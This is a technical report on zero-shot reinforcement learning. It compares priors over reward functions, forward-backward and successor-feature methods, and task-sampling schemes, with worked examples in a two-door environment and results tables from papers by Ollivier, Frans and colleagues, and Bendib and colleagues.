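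In a maze with 20 test goals, forward-backward representations scored 710 on one set of recordings, while features from an autoencoder scored 4. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input, and the coordinates $(x,y)$ are enough to describe a position in the maze. But a reward of the form $ax+by$ can't single out a place in the middle. On a ring of $n$ states, however, two features are enough to reach every state exactly if they are the sine and cosine of the position.

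### Average value as width

A policy's value is $\psi\cdot z$, so the best value from a state depends only on which feature totals the agent can achieve from there. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, call the set of achievable totals the behavioural space. They average over starting states, but each state $s$ also has a set of its own, $\Psi(s)$, and

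$$V_z^*(s) = \max_{\psi\in\Psi(s)}\psi\cdot z.$$

Suppose $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero. Then $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, and averaging over such pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z[V_z^*(s)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\psi\in\Psi(s)}\psi\cdot z - \min_{\psi\in\Psi(s)}\psi\cdot z\Big].$$

The difference in brackets is the width of the set of achievable totals in the direction of $z$, times the length of $z$. A state is therefore broadly valuable under this prior exactly when its set is wide on average.

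Shifting the whole set doesn't change its width, so features that every policy collects in equal amounts contribute nothing. The mean reward is also zero everywhere, so it sets a floor of zero, and all of the average value comes from choosing among policies. Differences between policies count only if the features record them.

In the two-door environment, with $\gamma$ close to 1 and values on the scale of POWER, the total for an agent that settles in an end state equals that state's features. If the weights in $z$ are independent with variance 1, a choice between two end states whose features are a distance $D$ apart is worth $D/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40D$. This figure and the other two-door figures below are this report's own arithmetic.

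Suppose altitude is the only feature, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ at 0 and 10 metres and $b_1$ to $b_4$ at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. Room A then has an average value of 3.99 and room B has 1.20. The end states at 1 and 2 metres add nothing to room B's average, because the best end state is the highest one if reward increases with altitude and the lowest one if it decreases.

With two features, the average value is proportional to the perimeter of the smallest convex shape around the points. If B's end states sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, B's average value is 0.80, and A's is the same if its two end states are 2 apart. An end state inside the square would again add nothing, since a weighted sum of features always has its maximum at the edge. This is also why coordinates fail as features in the maze, where they give the agent no reason to stop anywhere except the corners.

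Differences that can't be observed disappear in the same way. If two end states produce the same observation, no feature computed from that observation can tell them apart, so the choice between them has no width. Jeen and colleagues added noise to the observations that $B$ receives, while $F$ and the policy still received the true state, and performance fell because the agent misidentified its task. They address this by adding a memory of earlier observations, which can restore a distinction that the latest one lacks.

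### The zero-shot loss

Researchers usually judge zero-shot agents by their average return on a set of test tasks, but train them on something else because they don't know the distribution of those tasks. Ollivier proposes choosing a prior $\beta$ and training on the average return directly. If $\Phi(r)$ is the task vector for reward function $r$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\Big].$$

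If the task vector kept every detail of the reward function, the best possible loss would be minus the optimal value, averaged over reward functions and starting states. A short vector has to give many reward functions the same code, so they share a policy. As with an agent that never learns its reward function, the best shared policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward, here averaged over the reward functions with that code.

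An ideal agent of this kind has an average value between the optimal value for the overall mean reward, which requires no information about the task, and the average optimal value, which requires full information. How close a state's average value is to the upper bound depends on whether the task vector contains the information that matters in that state.

The result also implies that uncertainty about the reward doesn't make the agent hedge. If the mean reward for its code peaks at a state where it can stay, a patient agent goes there and stays, even though the actual reward may peak elsewhere. Ollivier notes that this is right only if the agent can't learn anything more about its reward after it starts.

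### Priors scaled by the data

Ollivier looks for priors that assume as little as possible about the tasks and still make sense in continuous environments. All of these priors rely on the data distribution $\rho$.

The white-noise prior gives every state an independent, normally distributed reward. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)^2])$, so in a finite environment the reward at $s$ has variance $1/\rho(s)$. Rarely recorded states therefore tend to get larger rewards and penalties than common ones.

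Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ each make up 0.4 of the recorded states and $b_1$ to $b_4$ each make up 0.05 (ignoring the few steps at the fork and in the rooms). The standard deviations are then 1.58 behind door A and 4.47 behind door B, so the average value is $0.56 \times 1.58 = 0.89$ in room A and $1.03 \times 4.47 = 4.60$ in room B. If all six end states were equally common, the averages would be 1.38 and 2.52. The uneven data more than triples the difference between the rooms, even though it doesn't change what the agent can do in either one. Room A would have the higher average if each end state behind door B appeared more than 3.3 times as often as each one behind door A.

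The scaling keeps the prior consistent when the environment is described in finer detail. Suppose the lamp at $a_1$ takes ten colours, each with a tenth of the data. Each colour's reward then has variance 25, and the average of the ten has variance 2.5, as before. Room A's average stays at 0.89 if the colour is random, but rises to about 7.7 if the agent picks it, because the agent can then choose among ten large rewards. An irrelevant distinction that the agent controls therefore adds far more value under white noise than under independent uniform rewards.

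The single-goal prior draws a goal from $\rho$ and gives it a reward of $1/\rho$. Each reachable end state therefore counts once, as with the density-scaled goals of the previous section. The scattered prior extends this to $k$ states drawn from $\rho$, each with a random weight $w$ that may be negative. If the weights are standard normal and the rewards are scaled by $1/\sqrt{k}$, the reward at each state $s$ has variance $1/\rho(s)$ for every $k$, and the prior approaches white noise as $k$ grows.

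| Prior, for the data above | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| One goal with reward $1/\rho$ | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| One scattered state with a normal weight | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| White noise | 0.89 | 4.60 |

Spreading the reward over more states nearly triples room B's average and barely moves room A's. A single scattered state falls behind door B only one time in five, and otherwise the agent has nothing to choose between there. White noise gives it four large rewards to choose from every time. (The goal in the top row always has a positive reward, so 1.00 of each figure is floor.)

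The Dirichlet prior assumes instead that neighbouring states have similar rewards. It replaces $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r^2]$ in the density with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[r^2],$$

so a reward function becomes less likely the more it jumps between consecutive recorded states. This puts correlated rewards, which reduce the value of choice, wherever the recorded agent moved back and forth. Suppose a passage joined $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a fifth of all recorded steps went through it. With $\alpha = 1$ (and leaving out the steps in from room A), the value of choosing between them would fall from 0.89 to 0.63. If the same two states lay next to each other but nobody had recorded a step between them, the prior would treat their rewards as unrelated.

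### Why successor features assume white noise

An agent with successor features acts as if its reward were $\phi(s)\cdot z$, the part that its features can express, and ignores the rest. Ollivier proves that this is optimal when rewards are drawn from a white noise prior. Under that prior, the part of the reward that the features miss has mean zero and is independent of the part they capture, so the mean reward given $z$ is exactly $\phi(s)\cdot z$. The same holds for the Dirichlet prior, or any other zero-mean Gaussian prior, if the agent computes $z$ with a formula that matches the prior.

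It generally fails for single goals. Suppose there is one feature, which numbers the end states from 1 for $a_1$ to 6 for $b_4$. With the reward scaled as above, the regression gives a goal $g$ a task vector $z$ proportional to $\phi(g)$. Each of the six goals has a different $z$, so $z$ identifies the goal. But all six values are positive, so an agent that maximises $\phi(s)\cdot z$ always goes to $b_4$, which is the right end state for only one of the six goals. An agent that treated $z$ as a label and learned the best policy for each label would succeed for all six.

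The first of these agents behaves as if $b_4$ were valuable in itself because it acts on a white-noise assumption when the tasks are of another kind. The distribution of goals does not cause this behavior, which would occur even if every goal were $a_1$.

### What the best single feature records

For a zero-mean Gaussian prior, Ollivier's Theorem 6 gives a formula for the loss that no longer involves sampling reward functions:

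$$-(1-\gamma)\,\ell_\beta = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_s d_{\pi_z}(s)\,\phi(s)\cdot z\Big].$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $C^{-1}$, and $d_{\pi_z}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi_z$ spends at $s$. Under white noise, $C$ is $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\phi^\top]$. If $\pi_z$ is the best policy for each $z$, the negative of the loss equals the average value from the width formula, averaged over starting states. Training features on this loss therefore favors features that make the sets of achievable totals as wide as possible. Doubling every feature wouldn't help, because it would halve the typical $z$.

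Training can repeat four steps: draw some task vectors, improve the policy for each, estimate which states each policy visits most often, and adjust the features to increase $\phi\cdot z$ in those states. VISR, a 2019 method, does almost exactly this, but its designers wanted the states that a policy visits to reveal as much as possible about its task vector. Ollivier shows that the two procedures differ only in how they normalise $z$ and $\phi$.

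These steps reinforce existing differences, and training a single feature is an extreme case. Suppose the agent can jump directly to any state. It goes to the state with the highest feature value when $z$ is positive and the state with the lowest when $z$ is negative. Training then raises the highest value and lowers the lowest, and the optimal feature is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else. In effect, the agent compares the rewards at two states and goes to the better one. This result holds for every Gaussian prior, including smooth ones, and approximately for a patient agent that can reach any state and stay there. Under a smooth prior, the two states tend to be far apart because nearby states have similar rewards.

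From the fork in the two-door environment, a patient agent's position is essentially the same. Under white noise, the best feature for comparing states with data shares $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ gives the fork an average value of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho_1}+\frac{1}{\rho_2}}.$$

With the data shares above, this is 0.89 for $a_1$ and $a_2$, 1.89 for one end state from each side, and 2.52 for any two end states behind door B. The optimal feature therefore compares two of B's end states. It is zero at $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the average value is 0 for room A and 2.52 for room B. Under the same prior with every end state recorded separately, the averages were 0.89 for room A and 4.60 for room B.

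Training may settle on another pair, since it reinforces whichever states are already ahead. If the feature is $+1$ at one end state behind door A, $-1$ at one behind door B and 0 elsewhere, the rooms tie at 0.40 each for a $z$ of variance 1 (0.59 for the variance in Theorem 6). They tie because each room has one end state that the feature records and at least one neutral alternative, and B's other two neutral end states add no value. The best sizes for this pair, though, are proportional to $1/\rho$ rather than equal, which gives room A 0.21 and room B 1.68.

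Ollivier takes such narrow features as a sign that Gaussian priors don't match the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing in sparse priors. Under a single-goal prior, a useful feature has to differ from state to state, because it must register a reward wherever it is. The loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the losses for its component priors, so training can alternate between them. It is unclear how much mixing helps, and *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* includes no experiments that would settle it. Ollivier also considers penalising variation in the agent's return across tasks. Under a white-noise prior, this amounts to penalising the agent for spending too much time in a few states.

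### A hand-made mixture of rewards

In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024), Frans, Park and colleagues drop the requirement that rewards be weighted sums of features. They evaluate a reward function at 32 recorded states and pass the state-reward pairs to an encoder, a neural network that outputs the task vector. A second network has to predict the rewards of other states from that vector, so the vector must capture the function's overall shape. They then freeze the encoder and train a policy on encoded reward functions.

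The reward functions come from three families in equal parts:

- Goal-reaching rewards of $-1$ per step until the agent reaches a goal. They draw the goals from the same mixture of current, future and random states as Choi and colleagues.
- Random linear functions of the state. Each weight is uniform between $-1$ and 1, but has a 90% chance of becoming zero, which favours simple functions.
- Small neural networks with random weights, whose output they clip to between $-1$ and 1.

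Frans and colleagues trained agents on every combination of reward families, with the same total amount of training, to see what each family contributes. The environment was AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot moves through a maze. They tested the agents on reaching goals, moving in a given direction, following a reward map made from procedural noise, and following hand-designed paths.

| Practice rewards | Goals | Direction | Noise map | Paths | Average |
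|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

Frans and colleagues conclude that performance improves with the diversity of the practice rewards, but most of the improvement comes from combining goals with linear functions. Adding random networks to those two raises the average score by 0.4, which is small next to the standard deviation of 7 across seeds. The networks help on noise maps and paths and hurt on goals and directions. The results show more clearly that agents do well on tasks that resemble their practice. Practicing only on goals gives the best score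 on goals and by far the worst on paths, and no agent scores above 7 on directions without practicing on linear functions.

The same pattern appears in comparisons with other methods. Averaged over all benchmarks, the agent with all three families scored 57 and forward-backward representations scored 24. But forward-backward representations led on tasks that reward speed, by 64 to 34 for a simulated walker and 51 to 20 for a simulated cheetah.

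An engineering decision can easily change what counts as an option. In AntMaze, Frans and colleagues left the robot's position out of the linear functions, which make up a third of the practice rewards, because the large scale of the coordinates made training unstable. Under these rewards, the robot's position does not matter in itself, so a junction is no better than a dead end unless it affects how the robot can move. Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether a best general prior exists.

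### Sampling task vectors

Successor features and forward-backward representations need only a distribution over task vectors $z$. Touati and colleagues draw half of these vectors uniformly from a sphere. For each of the others, they pick a random state from the data and compute the task vector for reaching it, so states become goals in proportion to how often they appear in the data.

Bendib and colleagues argue that uniform directions waste most of the training. A robot's body and the laws of physics limit it to a small part of feature space. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any such part, so nearly all behaviours earn nearly the same return. Their Proposition 4.1 says that if $z$ is uniform on a sphere of radius 1, then

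$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\psi^\pi\cdot z)\big] = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the feature totals along their principal directions, taken across policies. The proof needs only one fact about the sphere, that the average of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $d$.

They add that the right-hand side goes to zero as $d$ grows. This also assumes that each new dimension adds less and less variance, which is plausible for a fixed environment, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. The result also depends on the length of $z$. Touati and colleagues use a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which cancels the factor $1/d$, so the variance doesn't shrink. The proposition therefore combines a real problem of alignment with an effect of how $z$ is scaled.

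In the two-door example with unit-length task vectors, average values shrink as the number of features grows, and so does the difference between the doors. Being able to choose between two end states whose features are a distance 1 apart is worth about 0.06 with 50 features and 0.01 with 1,000. The order of the doors stays the same, but a learned value function with a fixed amount of error is less likely to rank them correctly.

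Bendib and colleagues instead derive their tasks from the recordings. They cut out random stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each, and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the unit task vector that gives that stretch the highest reward. They then fit a smooth distribution (a mixture of Gaussians) to 10,000 such vectors and draw practice tasks from it.

Across several feature-learning methods and three simulated robots, this raised average performance by 20%. A separate comparison of sampling rules shows where the gain comes from:

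| Source of practice tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recorded trajectories | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Recorded stretches | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Smooth distribution fitted to stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

In this table, behavioural sampling beats uniform sampling by 25% on Cheetah, 9% on Walker and 11% on Quadruped. The Quadruped gain is 70 points, which is smaller than the 124-point spread that Bendib and colleagues report for uniform sampling on Quadruped. On Cheetah and Walker, less than half of the gain comes from using recorded stretches, and the rest comes from smoothing. They attribute the gain from smoothing to new tasks that lie between the recorded ones.

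The evidence on feature dimension is stronger. With uniform sampling, scores often dropped sharply beyond about 100 features and came close to failure on Cheetah and Walker at 750 and 1,000, while with behavioural sampling they stayed fairly stable. Mixing uniform tasks back in lowered performance for almost every method, though less clearly on Quadruped. Bendib and colleagues compare against purely uniform sampling, not Touati and colleagues' half-and-half mixture, so the 20% may overstate the gain over established practice.

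### Whether tasks from data favour typical behaviour

Bendib and colleagues measure how well agents perform but not which states they value. There is reason to expect their tasks to favour states near typical behaviour, though this is an inference, not one of their findings.

When task vectors are drawn uniformly over directions, $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, so the mean reward is zero and a state's average value comes entirely from width. Task vectors derived from behaviour aren't balanced in this way. If most recorded stretches of behaviour involve moving forwards, most tasks reward moving forwards and few reward the opposite. The mean reward for forward motion is then positive, which raises the average value of states from which the agent can easily keep moving forwards, even before counting the benefit of choosing a different policy for each task.

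The two-door example illustrates the effect if each end state has its own feature and each recorded stretch stays within one end state. A behavioural task vector then rewards one end state, drawn in proportion to its frequency in the data. The table uses the earlier data shares, with $z$ of length 1 and no smoothing. In the "plain" columns, each feature is 1 at its end state. In the "scaled" columns, it is $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, which makes $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi\phi^\top]$ the identity matrix, a condition that both groups' training encourages.

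| Task vectors | A, plain | B, plain | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform directions | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.96 |
| Behavioural | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Half of each | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.43 |

Behavioural sampling ranks room A first with either kind of feature, because the recorded agent spent 80% of its time there. Uniform directions rank room B first. With scaled features, these directions are white noise at a fixed length, which favours B because its end states are rare. For the half-and-half mixture, the room that ranks first depends on how the features are scaled. The same recordings can therefore make either the rarely visited room or the commonly visited one look more valuable, depending on how the engineer turns them into tasks.

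Real recordings should show a milder version of this, because the smoothing adds tasks that nobody recorded. Bendib and colleagues' data also came from a novelty-seeking exploration method, so even its typical behaviour was varied. Tasks don't seem to be more useful for training just because they resemble the data, since whole trajectories, which average over the most recorded behaviour, gave the worst results on Walker and Quadruped. But Bendib and colleagues list as a limitation that their distribution may underrepresent feasible but rarely observed behaviours.

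Recordings from a narrow source, such as a robot that mostly stands still, would provide a better test. An experimenter could train two agents with the same features, one on uniform directions and the other on behavioural ones, and average each agent's learned values over its own practice tasks. If the inference is right, the second agent should rank commonly recorded states clearly higher than the first.
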